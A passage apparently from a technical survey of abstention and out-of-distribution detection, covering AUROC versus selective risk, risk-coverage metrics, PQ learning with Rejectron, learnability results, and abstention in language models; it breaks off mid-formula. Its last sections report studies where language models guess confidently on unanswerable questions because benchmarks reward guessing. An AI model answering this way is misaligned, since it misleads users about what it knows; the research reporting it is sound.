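AUROC compares the novelty scores of OOD and in-distribution inputs without using the model's predictions. For example, the bike model's set score separated winter from the training seasons with an AUROC of 100%. The AUROC would have been the same whether the winter forecasts were off by 5 rentals or by 500.

### The best detector with the worst risk

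In the 2023 paper that derives the rule for combining novelty with expected error, Franc and colleagues compare four scores on simulated single-feature data where they know every probability. The three known classes are normally distributed around −1, 1 and 3, each with a variance of 1, and the OOD inputs cluster around 3 with a variance of 0.2. All four methods use the same optimal classifier, and each must accept at least 70% of in-distribution inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs.

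| Score | AUROC | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.88 | 0.157 |
| Expected loss + 0.2 × likelihood ratio | 0.86 | 0.143 |
| Expected loss | 0.76 | Limits not met |
| Expected loss + any multiple of likelihood ratio | 0.88 | 0.133 |

The likelihood ratio is the best possible detector, but it had the highest selective risk of the three methods that met the limits. It rejects inputs near 3, where the OOD inputs are, although the classifier is right on about 91% of the in-distribution inputs there. It accepts inputs near 0, halfway between the first two classes, where the classifier is right only about half the time. Expected loss instead accepts too many OOD inputs, because they lie where the classifier is confident.

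The two figures in the last row come from different mixes. Franc and colleagues chose the best multiple separately for each point on the ROC curve, so this method matches the likelihood ratio's AUROC. The mix with a risk of 0.133 would have a lower AUROC.

On real images too, the score with the higher AUROC can lead to more errors on the inputs the model accepts. With handwritten digits as the training data and letters as the OOD set, ViM had the highest AUROC of six existing scores (0.983) and the softmax score had the lowest (0.936). But when the model accepted 80% of the digits, its error rate on the accepted digits was 0.19% with ViM and 0.01% with softmax. Both rates are so low that the choice would hardly matter for digits.

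### Errors that perfect detection leaves

Even a detector with an AUROC of 1 can reject the wrong inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier that is right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% of images with doubled brightness. If the model receives 1,000 of each and rejects all the brightened images using a detector that separates the two groups perfectly, it discards 804 correct predictions and accepts 63 wrong ones. At four times the original brightness, accuracy is 37.9%, so rejecting those images, also with an AUROC of 1, would prevent 621 errors and discard 379 correct predictions.

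Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should test failure detection instead of OOD detection, meaning that a score should reject the inputs the model gets wrong. Retraining a model can change which inputs those are without changing which are in distribution. They tested six scores on 27 OOD sets with two network designs and concluded that very good OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety.

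Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, sort the errors of a deployed classifier into three types:

- Type A errors occur on in-distribution inputs.
- Type B errors occur on inputs from new classes, where every prediction is wrong.
- Type C errors occur on covariate-shifted inputs from known classes.

In the example with doubled brightness, the classifier makes 63 type A errors and 196 type C errors. If 1,000 images of new classes are added, it also makes 1,000 type B errors. A perfect detector of new classes would prevent all the type B errors but leave 259 errors among the 2,000 accepted images, or 13%. Rejecting the brightened images too would reduce the error rate to 6.3%, but it would also discard 804 correct predictions. With a loss of 1 per error, rejecting these images is worthwhile only if the loss per rejection is below about 0.2.

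Most OOD benchmarks measure only whether a detector would prevent type B errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that for most applications it is unrealistic to assume that label-preserving shifts cause no failures. Liang and colleagues therefore put all three groups in one test set and measure coverage and selective risk on the whole set.

### Detection and regret

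Paplhám and colleagues extend the comparison to regret, the part of a model's expected loss that a better predictor could avoid. They work out the ideal score for four tasks that researchers use to evaluate estimates of epistemic uncertainty:

| Task | Ideal score for an input |
|---|---|
| OOD detection | Likelihood ratio |
| Selective prediction | Expected loss of the model's prediction |
| Minimizing regret | That loss minus the best predictor's |
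| Active learning (choosing which input to label next) | Expected fall in average loss after retraining with its label |

The ideal scores for OOD detection and selective prediction can rank very different inputs highest. Paplhám and colleagues compared them on a simulated regression problem where one region had a fast-changing signal, another had few training data and a third had a lot of noise. They took the 20% of inputs that each score ranked highest. Of the inputs in either set, at most 1% were in both.

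To test real methods, they needed true label probabilities, which ordinary data sets don't provide. They used images that several people had labeled, and took the share of people who chose each label as its probability. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They ranked 14 methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty by AUROC for OOD detection, and again by average regret on accepted images across all levels of coverage. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

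| Data | Near OOD sets | Far OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| DCIC, eight data sets including plankton and tree species (median) | – | 0.21 |
| APPA-REAL, ages estimated from faces | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The DCIC median covers only five of the eight data sets because on the other three the regret ranking changed too much between training runs. On CIFAR-10H the ranking was stable, with a correlation of 0.93 between runs.

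On CIFAR-10H, an ensemble of separately trained networks was the best of the 14 methods at detecting near OOD images but eighth on regret. SWAG, which samples networks from the last stage of training, was eleventh on detection and second on regret. One method came last on both, and without it the correlation between the two for near OOD sets would drop from 0.18 to about −0.03. These results use log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Under two other losses, including 0/1 loss, the correlations on CIFAR-10H were between 0.22 and 0.53, so the disagreement depends partly on how error is measured.

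Selective risk was a much better guide to regret, and it requires only one label per image. Rankings by selective risk and by regret had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H and at least 0.9 on APPA-REAL. But the correlation depends on the data, and on one set of tree photographs it fell to 0.25 when the networks learned from the full spread of human labels, which left less of their loss as regret.

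The score that gives the highest coverage under limits on both selective risk and average regret is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic parts of the expected loss. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the epistemic part gets at least half of the total weight. Equal weights give Chow's rule, and putting all the weight on the epistemic part gives the regret rule.

Suppose people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on one image, and so does the classifier. Under log loss, the aleatoric part is 0.69 and the epistemic part, the regret, is zero. Everyone agrees that a second image shows a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so the aleatoric part is zero and the regret is 0.60. With equal weights, the first image has the higher score, but the second does once regret has more than about 54% of the weight. On all but one data set, the best weighted sum of a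 current method's two estimates came only 3–9% closer to the ideal than its best single estimate, in the median over methods. One reason is that expected loss and regret rank the images similarly on most of the data sets, so a single score could be almost ideal for every weighting. Separate estimates could help on two data sets where the rankings clearly differ, but those of current methods still gained only 4% and 9% there.

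This study measured regret only on in-distribution test images, which is its main limitation for a reject option under shift. The low correlations show that a good OOD detector may be poor at finding avoidable errors on familiar kinds of image, but not which method would avoid the most regret on images from a new hospital or camera. Measuring that would require repeated labels for the new images too. The human labels also only approximate the true probabilities, and the study used one network architecture per data set and three to five training runs.

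### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, so it does include the model's errors. Take ten inputs: six that a classifier gets right (R), two from known classes that it gets wrong (W), and two from new classes (N), which it can't get right. Suppose two novelty scores put them in the following orders, from most to least familiar:

Score 1: W W R R R R R R N N

Score 2: R R R R R N R W N W

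Score 1 has an AUROC of 1 for OOD detection, because both new-class inputs come last. Score 2 puts 12 of the 16 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.75. Their selective risks are:

| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 40% |
| Score 2 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 25% | 40% |

Score 2 is better at low coverage, and the two are equal at 80%. Researchers usually summarize such a curve by the area under it (AURC). According to Franc and colleagues, this area is the average of the selective risks at equally spaced levels of coverage, or the expected risk if the target coverage is picked at random. The average over all ten levels is 0.52 for score 1 and 0.13 for score 2. A random order would give 0.40 on average, so by this measure score 1, the perfect OOD detector, is worse than chance.

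The area weights confident errors heavily. An error in first place adds to the selective risk at all ten levels, so it contributes (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10 = 0.29 to the area, while an error in last place contributes 0.01. Score 1's two confident errors therefore account for 0.49 of its area of 0.52.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can reverse a comparison on real data. On CIFAR-10, one method classified more accurately than another and was better at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, but its area was worse because of a handful of confident errors out of 446. Those errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

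They propose replacing selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, including rejected ones. The area under that curve, AUGRC, is 0.22 for score 1, 0.11 for score 2 and 0.22 for a random order. For a large test set under 0/1 loss,

AUGRC = (1 − a) · p(1 − p) + ½(1 − p)²

where p is the classifier's accuracy and a is the probability that a random correct prediction looks more familiar than a random wrong one. Improving either p or a always improves AUGRC. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six data sets, and on five of them, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which three scores came out on top.

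Generalized risk also has a drawback, because a model can lower it just by rejecting more inputs. If a model accepts 10% of its inputs and gets a fifth of those wrong, its generalized risk is only 2%. That figure would mislead a patient who receives one of the accepted diagnoses, since 20% of them are wrong. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk at the chosen threshold for informing such patients, and AUGRC for comparing methods in general.

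Both areas also average over coverage levels that a designer may never use. Liang and colleagues therefore report partial areas, up to a given coverage, for applications where low risk matters more than accepting many inputs. They also warn that scores should be compared on the same classifier, since a better classifier improves the curve regardless of which score is used.

A risk-coverage curve can show that stricter rejection increases the risk, which can't be seen from a single area. With score 1, reducing coverage from 80% to 20% raises the risk from 25% to 100%. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states the condition for avoiding this: the model must be no more accurate, on average, on the inputs that each stricter threshold removes than on those that remain. In a test on film ratings split by time, a confidence score based on the number of past ratings violated the condition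 as often as a random score did.

### Fixing the acceptance rates

Franc and colleagues recommend the measure they used in their simulated comparison, the selective risk on in-distribution inputs under limits on the acceptance rates for in-distribution and OOD inputs. A method that can't meet both limits fails, as expected loss did. This measure covers both detection and classification errors, but the choice of limits could change which method does best. Like the cost model, it also penalizes correct predictions on OOD inputs, so it doesn't suit covariate shift.

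*SIEVES* (2026) instead holds the risk fixed and reports the coverage a model achieves at error rates from 1% to 30%. This also works for covariate shift, as long as the shifted inputs have labels.

### When AUROC is close to chance

A detector with a low AUROC can still make useful rejections. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of materials, in 264 combinations of property, network and held-out group of materials. The highest average AUROC was 0.531, yet rejecting the materials with the highest novelty scores removed large errors more often than random rejection did. On a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is rejection in the ideal order, the detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37.

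The networks made larger errors on the held-out group in only 153 of the 264 combinations. In the other 111, a perfect detector would have rejected materials that the network predicted, on average, at least as well as familiar ones. In the 153 combinations where the held-out group was harder, the AUROC of scores based on distance or density tended to rise with the difference in error.

### The case for AUROC

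AUROC requires far less information than these alternatives. To compute it, researchers only have to know which data set each input came from. Selective risk on shifted inputs requires the inputs' true labels, which a hospital may need a specialist to provide, and regret requires several labels per input. AUROC also requires no estimate of how harmful an error or a rejection will be in deployment. Unlike a risk-coverage curve for a mixed test set, it doesn't depend on the share of OOD inputs, which Franc and colleagues note is often unrealistically high in benchmarks, above one half.

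AUROC is the best guide to abstention when OOD inputs come from new classes, because every prediction on them is wrong. If the classifier also makes few errors on known classes, nearly all its errors are on OOD inputs, and AUROC is close to the probability that a wrong prediction has a higher novelty score than a correct one. This no longer holds under covariate shift or with a less accurate classifier. AUROC then measures how well a score separates two data sets. That may still be useful for developing detectors or monitoring a change of conditions, but it can't justify a rule for abstaining.

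### What to report

A report on a model with a reject option should let readers work out what it would do at its actual threshold. It should state:

- the model's accuracy without rejection, separately for in-distribution inputs and each kind of covariate shift, and the number of inputs in each group
- the threshold and the data used to choose it, including any OOD data
- the coverage and selective risk at that threshold for each of those groups, the number of correct predictions it discards, and the share of new-class inputs it accepts
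- the share of new classes and of shifted inputs assumed in any overall figure
- the full risk-coverage curve, compared with random rejection and with the softmax score for the same classifier
- the target risk, if there is one, and the risk on test data at the threshold meant to achieve it, a comparison that *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) makes over a range of targets
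- AUROC for new classes and for covariate shift, as separate figures

A report that gives an area should also explain how it was calculated. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that the area depends on the range of coverage used for normalization, and that pooling predictions from several test folds can give a quite different result from averaging the folds' areas. When inputs have tied scores, *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the expected risk under a random order of those inputs, so that the result doesn't depend on how the file was sorted.

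## Can abstention come with a guarantee under any shift?

An algorithm can guarantee few errors under any covariate shift, but only if it may abstain, can examine unlabeled inputs from deployment, and has a class of models that contains the true relation between input and label. A conformal threshold doesn't require such a class, but it only bounds the false-alarm rate on in-distribution inputs and doesn't guarantee few errors on shifted ones.

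### Learning an interval

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple problem to show what such a guarantee requires. A number is positive if it lies in an unknown interval and negative otherwise. The learner sees training points with their labels and must then label test points that may come from anywhere.

Suppose the positive points form an interval, and the training data labels 3, 4 and 5 positive and 1 and 8 negative. Everything between 3 and 5 must be positive, and everything below 1 or above 8 must be negative. But the interval could end on either side of 6. If every test point is at 6, a learner that has to predict may be wrong on all of them, whichever label it picks. A learner that abstains between 1 and 3 and between 5 and 8 makes no errors.

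Abstention alone is not enough if all the training points are negative. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The positive interval could lie in any gap between neighboring points, so the label of every new point is undetermined. If the learner rejects all the gaps, it rejects almost every future input, even without a shift. If it accepts a gap, all the test points might fall there and be positive.

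Unlabeled test points solve this problem. Suppose there are 1,000 of these too. The learner predicts "negative" in any gap that contains at most 20 of them and abstains in the other gaps. The positive interval contains no training points, so it fits inside one gap, and the learner makes at most 20 errors. Without a shift, the average gap contains about one test point, and the chance that at least one gap contains more than 20 is about 1 in 2,000. If a shift puts 300 test points in one gap, the learner abstains on them.

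### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call their general framework PQ learning. P is the distribution of training inputs, Q is the distribution of test inputs, and both may be anything. The same unknown function f, from a known class C, determines the labels in both. The learner receives labeled examples from P and unlabeled inputs from Q, and its selective classifier has two rates:

err_Q = P(an input from Q is accepted and misclassified)

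rej_P = P(an input from P is rejected)

The learner must keep the sum of err_Q and rej_P below a chosen limit with high probability, for every P, Q and f. Rejecting everything would make err_Q zero but rej_P equal to 1.

The definition limits rejections on P because no useful limit on Q is possible in general. If Q has nothing in common with P, the model may have to reject every test input. The rejection rate on Q is at most rej_P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, if 40% of winter days have the same mix of weather as autumn and the rest have weather that never occurs in autumn, the distance is 0.6. A model that rejects 2% of autumn days then rejects at most 62% of winter days.

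Like generalized risk, err_Q is a share of all inputs, so it can be low just because the model rejects most of them. A designer who needs reliable answers should also check coverage on Q.

### Rejecting where classifiers disagree

The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, uses the model-based definition of extrapolation. It takes n labeled training examples and n unlabeled test inputs:

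1. Fit a classifier h to the training examples.
2. Find another classifier c in the class that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the still accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. In the interval example with only negative training points, h labels everything negative and c is an interval that fills the gap between training points containing the most test inputs.

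To find c, the algorithm gives each accepted test input the opposite of h's label, makes n + 1 copies of each training example, and fits a classifier to the combined data. The copies give the training data priority. Rejectron was the main motivation for Ginsberg and colleagues' Detectron, which also prioritizes the training data.

The algorithm makes few errors because the true function f is one of the candidates in step 2, since it agrees with h on the training data. If h accepted and misclassified more than a share ε of the test inputs, f would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm could not stop.

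Every c agrees with h on the training data, so the algorithm never rejects a training input. A sufficiently simple rule that accepts all n training inputs is unlikely to reject many new inputs from P.

### The bound

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron has err_Q ≤ 2ε* and rej_P ≤ ε*, where

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

The algorithm uses ε* as its stopping threshold ε. The number d is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility defined as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals have d = 2, because they can label two points in all four ways but can't label three points positive, negative, positive.

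For intervals with δ = 0.05, 10,000 training examples and as many test inputs guarantee an error rate of at most 26% and a rejection rate of at most 13%. With a million of each, the limits are 3.1% and 1.5%. These limits are for the worst case, and the rule for the gaps did much better with far fewer points.

However, the general rate can't be much better. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes and distributions, every learner's errors and rejections add up to at least a constant times √(d/n) in expectation. Without a shift, ordinary learning has an error of about d/n, ignoring logarithms. Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as much data for PQ learning, but only about 10 times as much for ordinary learning.

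A similar guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows the classifier replaces any number of inputs in a fixed test set. The adversary might find one misclassified image and submit it thousands of times. Each copy can look ordinary on its own, but together they form a suspicious cluster.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lowercase letters, then built a test set in which half the images were near-copies of a few misclassified ones. SelectiveNet, a network with a built-in reject option, failed on the copies because it had learned what to reject without seeing the test set. With a second model trained to tell training images from test images, the classifier had low error and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet did well when the unusual half consisted of uppercase letters instead, rejecting 46% of that test set with an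 error rate of 0.8%.

### A fixed cost for abstaining

Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that rejecting every input whose label the training data leave undetermined can mean rejecting everything, even if P and Q are the same. In the interval example with only negative training points, a tiny positive interval could lie around any new point, so no new point's label is determined.

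They instead give each abstention a fixed cost α, as in Chow's rule, and minimize the worst possible average loss on the test set. Let V be the set of classifiers in the class that agree with all the training labels, and let a_i be the probability of abstaining on test input x_i. The algorithm chooses the a_i to minimize

max over g in V of (1/n) Σ [a_i α + (1 − a_i) ℓ(g(x_i), h(x_i))]

Everything in this expression is known. The true function is somewhere in V, so the actual loss can't exceed the maximum.

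In the interval example, suppose α = 0.1. Abstaining on all 1,000 test points gives an average loss of 0.1 per point. If there is no shift, the fullest gap contains about 10 test points, so predicting "negative" everywhere has a worst-case average loss of about 0.01. If 300 test points are in one gap, predicting on them could add 0.3 to the average loss, while abstaining on them adds 0.03. The method's choice depends on how many labels could be wrong at the same time, not just on whether each label could be wrong.

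For classification, Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected loss is at most

α · TV(P, Q) + 2d · log₂(3n) / n

where TV is the total variation distance. With α = 0.1, d = 2 and n = 10,000, the second term is about 0.006. If the distance is 0.6, the bound is 0.066. The second term shrinks as fast as the error of ordinary learning because the method has no separate limit on rejections from P. It only has to keep the total cost on the test set low.

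The distance can overestimate the harm from a shift. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1, and Q is uniform between 0 and 0.5. The distance is 0.5, which adds 0.05 to the bound when α = 0.1. But no input is more than twice as common under Q as under P, so an error rate of 1% under P can't exceed 2% under Q. Kalai and Kanade give a sharper bound that accounts for this.

The method extends to linear regression, where it runs in polynomial time. The loss there is the model's regret, the squared difference between its prediction and the true average at x. A bike-rental model could use this method if average rentals were a linear function of its inputs in winter as well as autumn.

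### Reducing the computation

For classification, both algorithms need a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labeled data, even if no classifier fits the data perfectly. This is NP-hard for many simple classes, including rules that label an input positive if it has at least one of several features, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show that PQ learning needs only a procedure that handles one-sided noise, as when avoiding false positives takes priority over almost everything else. They also prove that no easier procedure would suffice, because a PQ learner can be used to solve the one-sided problem.

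Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, divides the inputs by predicted label, then separates training inputs from test inputs within each group. To see why the division matters, suppose the classifiers are straight lines through the origin, the training inputs are the points u and −u, and the test inputs also include v and −v. The training labels don't determine the labels of v and −v, so the model should reject those two points. But every line through the origin puts v and −v on opposite sides, so none can separate this pair from u and −u. After the division, the inputs that h labels positive include only one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate those two.

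*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) makes PQ learning faster by assuming a simple training distribution, such as a Gaussian. The method looks for a polynomial whose squared values are much larger on average for the test inputs than for the training inputs. It rejects the test inputs with the largest values, because nearly all of them must come from the shift. It repeats this until no such polynomial remains, then fits a classifier to the training data with polynomial regression.

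For a linear boundary and any fixed error limit ε, the new method takes polynomial time, while earlier methods could take time exponential in a power of the number of features. But if no linear boundary fits perfectly, the polynomial's exponent grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 for ε = 0.1, so the result is far from practical.

Another approach, called testable learning with distribution shift, lets the model refuse a whole test set. If there is no shift, it must accept the set and predict accurately. Earlier algorithms compared the averages of features and of their products in the training and test data, and could refuse a set because of a shift much smaller than the allowed error, ε. Goel and colleagues' algorithms tolerate a total variation distance of up to a constant times ε. With the earlier algorithms, a hospital with a few unusual scans among many ordinary ones could get no predictions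 for any of them.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) also applies selective prediction to imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by copying an expert. Here, abstaining means handing control back to the expert when the environment changes.

### When is detection itself learnable?

PQ learning requires a model to avoid errors on the inputs it accepts, not to recognize which inputs are OOD. It also uses test inputs, which many OOD detectors don't have. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when a detector can succeed after training only on in-distribution (ID) examples. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, some algorithm approaches the best result possible in its model class at a rate that holds for every allowed pair of ID and OOD distributions.

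If every pair is allowed, detection is not learnable for any nontrivial class, whether success means low risk or high AUROC. For AUROC, an example with two kinds of day shows this. Suppose half of training days are dry and half wet. If the new season is always wet, ranking wet days as more novel has an AUROC of 0.75, because a wet day ranks above every dry day and ties with every wet one. If the new season is always dry, the same ranking has an AUROC of 0.25, and the opposite ranking would have 0.75. The training data are identical in both cases, and any ranking averages 0.5 over the two, so more training data can't help.

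Detection is difficult in this example because the distributions overlap, but Fang and colleagues prove that it can remain unlearnable even when they don't. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary learning, but here it can be an obstacle, because a hypothesis class with finite VC dimension may not contain a good detector for every possible arrangement of ID and OOD inputs.

For fully connected neural networks, they find that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 28-by-28 grayscale images with 256 brightness levels. With a single known class and finitely many inputs, learnability also requires the model class to contain almost every way of dividing inputs into accepted and rejected ones.

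The impossibility results no longer hold under narrower assumptions. If there are only finitely many possible ID distributions and the input space is bounded, low-risk detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds: for each ID distribution, one detector must be nearly optimal both on ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them. This condition is plausible when new images differ clearly from the training images in both class and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

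### Letting the sample size vary

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the definition of learnability. They let the number of training examples vary with the pair of distributions, instead of requiring one sample size that works for every pair. The algorithm still receives only in-distribution (ID) examples, so it has to decide from those when it has enough. The table shows when detection is learnable under each definition.

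| Assumption | Sample size fixed in advance | Sample size may vary |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Only if the spread of ID inputs has a known limit | Yes |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density is smooth to a known degree | Only if the spread of ID inputs has a known limit | Yes |
| No overlap, and ID inputs fill a convex region in two or more dimensions | No | No |
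| The same, and ID inputs have a density | No | Yes |

The result for a known distance τ has a simple proof. A detector that accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example never accepts an OOD input, because no OOD input can be that close. It may reject too many ordinary inputs, but adding enough training examples makes that rate acceptably low. This is the nearest-neighbor score with k = 1, except that the threshold comes from an assumption about OOD inputs.

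No fixed sample size works for every distribution. If the ID inputs form 10 equally common clusters that are far apart and smaller than τ, 1,000 examples will almost certainly cover them all. If there are 10,000 such clusters, 1,000 examples cover at most a tenth of them, so the detector rejects at least 90% of ID inputs.

For a convex region with a density, the detector accepts only inputs inside the convex hull of the training data. Again, it never accepts an OOD input, and with enough data it accepts nearly all ID inputs. But this can require more data than is available. In CIFAR-10, for example, all the test images lie outside the hull of the 50,000 training images.

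The result in the first row of the table also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if a class with finite VC dimension contains a perfect detector for every allowed pair of distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri give a counterexample with a VC dimension of 1, in which each detector accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. A finite set of ID examples doesn't reveal which number to exclude. Their positive results therefore depend on separation, smoothness or shape, and ID examples alone can't confirm that the OOD inputs are far away.

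### How far are deep networks from these assumptions?

Rejectron's bound requires the true function to be in the model class. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of up to η on both the training and test distributions, no method can guarantee that the error and rejection rates are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 2%. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that PQ learning may be especially difficult where models can't achieve low error.

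The labels must also follow the same function in both distributions. Colored MNIST violates this because the association between color and label reverses. A new class violates it too if the correct label isn't available to the model. Rejectron may still reject such inputs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The bound is also uninformative for large networks. With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, and 50,000 test inputs, ε* is below 1 only if the VC dimension is below about 540. Networks with millions of weights generally have a far higher VC dimension. For a VC dimension of one million, reducing ε* to 10% would take about 20 billion examples from each distribution.

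This problem affects the algorithm as well as the proof. If a network is flexible enough to fit any labels on the training and test inputs together, step 2 of Rejectron can always find a classifier that agrees with h on all the training data and disagrees on every new test input. The algorithm would then reject the whole test set even without a shift. Practical methods avoid this by limiting how the second network trains, or by comparing its disagreement with the level seen on ordinary data, but the theorem doesn't cover those choices.

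Ordinary network training also may not find the classifier that disagrees most. If it doesn't, Rejectron may stop too early and accept inputs that it should have rejected. In their experiment with letters, Goldwasser and colleagues replaced the exact procedure with a simplified, single-round method that used random forests and neural networks. Its success is evidence that comparing training and test inputs can help, but the theorem doesn't guarantee similar results on other data.

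## Do these methods carry over to language models?

A reject option is easy to add to a language model, because the model can write "I don't know" instead of an answer. Novelty scores are harder to carry over, because usually only the developer of a large model knows what is in its training data.

### Unknown training data

Developers train large language models on much of the public web, along with books and code, and most don't publish a full list of their training data. Outsiders therefore can't measure how far a question is from its nearest training example. They often can't even check for contamination, where the training data include a test question word for word.

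Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used fully open models and could therefore partly check for contamination. Of 1,000 test questions, 86 overlapped with data from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. Leaving out those questions didn't change the result of any main test. The check did not cover the much larger body of text that the models learned from first.

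The clearest boundary of the training data available to outsiders is its end date, which developers often publish. But an input may not look novel even if its correct answer has changed since that date. For example, the question "Who is the prime minister?" is still familiar after an election puts someone new in office.

### Many right answers

A model's own probabilities are also harder to use with text, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model would write "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "Lyon" with probability 0.1. With a rejection cost of 0.2, applying Chow's rule to exact wordings would make the model abstain, even though it gives Paris a total probability of 0.9.

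One way around this is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and measure the probability the model assigns to "yes". Researchers call this measured confidence P(True). It can differ from stated confidence, the number the model writes when asked how sure it is.

### Unfamiliar, unanswerable or wrong

An unfamiliar question isn't necessarily hard for a language model. For example, the sum of two random twelve-digit numbers is almost certainly not in the training data, but a current model can compute it.

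A question can be unanswerable even when it is of a familiar kind. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Any definite answer would be unjustified, as it would be for an image from a new class. But the right reply is to ask for the weight, and a language model can write that request, so training can teach it to do so.

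A model can also get a familiar, answerable question wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if known. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper shows that such errors are expected even with error-free training data, because birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. A novelty score may not help, because questions about different people's birthdays look much alike.

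Early research focused on unfamiliar inputs and the errors they cause. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang mixed questions from a model's training domain with questions from other domains, and trained a second model to predict which of the first model's answers would be wrong. Ren and colleagues (2022) applied Mahalanobis scores to models that summarize and translate text. They tested whether the scores could detect unfamiliar inputs and help select good outputs.

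### Abstaining on unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench tests whether language models abstain when a question is unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 models questions from 20 data sets, including more than 35,000 that the models should not answer definitively. Some had false premises, some had no known answer, and some lacked necessary details. To make unanswerable math problems, the researchers deleted everything before the final question. Another language model judged whether each reply counted as an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

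Depending on the data set, models abstained on anywhere from almost none to almost all of the unanswerable questions. Model size had little effect. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well on average.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. In two reasoning models, abstention was 24% lower on average than in the ordinary models they were built from, and it fell even in math and science, where such training is meant to help. When one of the models was allowed to reason at greater length, its answers became more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning often included expressions of uncertainty but still ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain.

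A prompt that described when to abstain improved the results and added few unnecessary abstentions. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the 24% figure is based on two pairs, so it may not apply to current reasoning models.

A test of abstention also has to count the questions a model should answer but declines. In *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark designed with contamination in mind, the small model Qwen3-8B abstained on all the questions it should have declined, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B abstained on only 11% of the questions it should have declined.

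### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers encourage guessing by optimizing models for benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They found this kind of grading in nine of ten popular benchmarks.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the rest, while the other guesses and gets 8 of the 40 right. The guesser scores 68 against 60, although it also gives 32 wrong answers.

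Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

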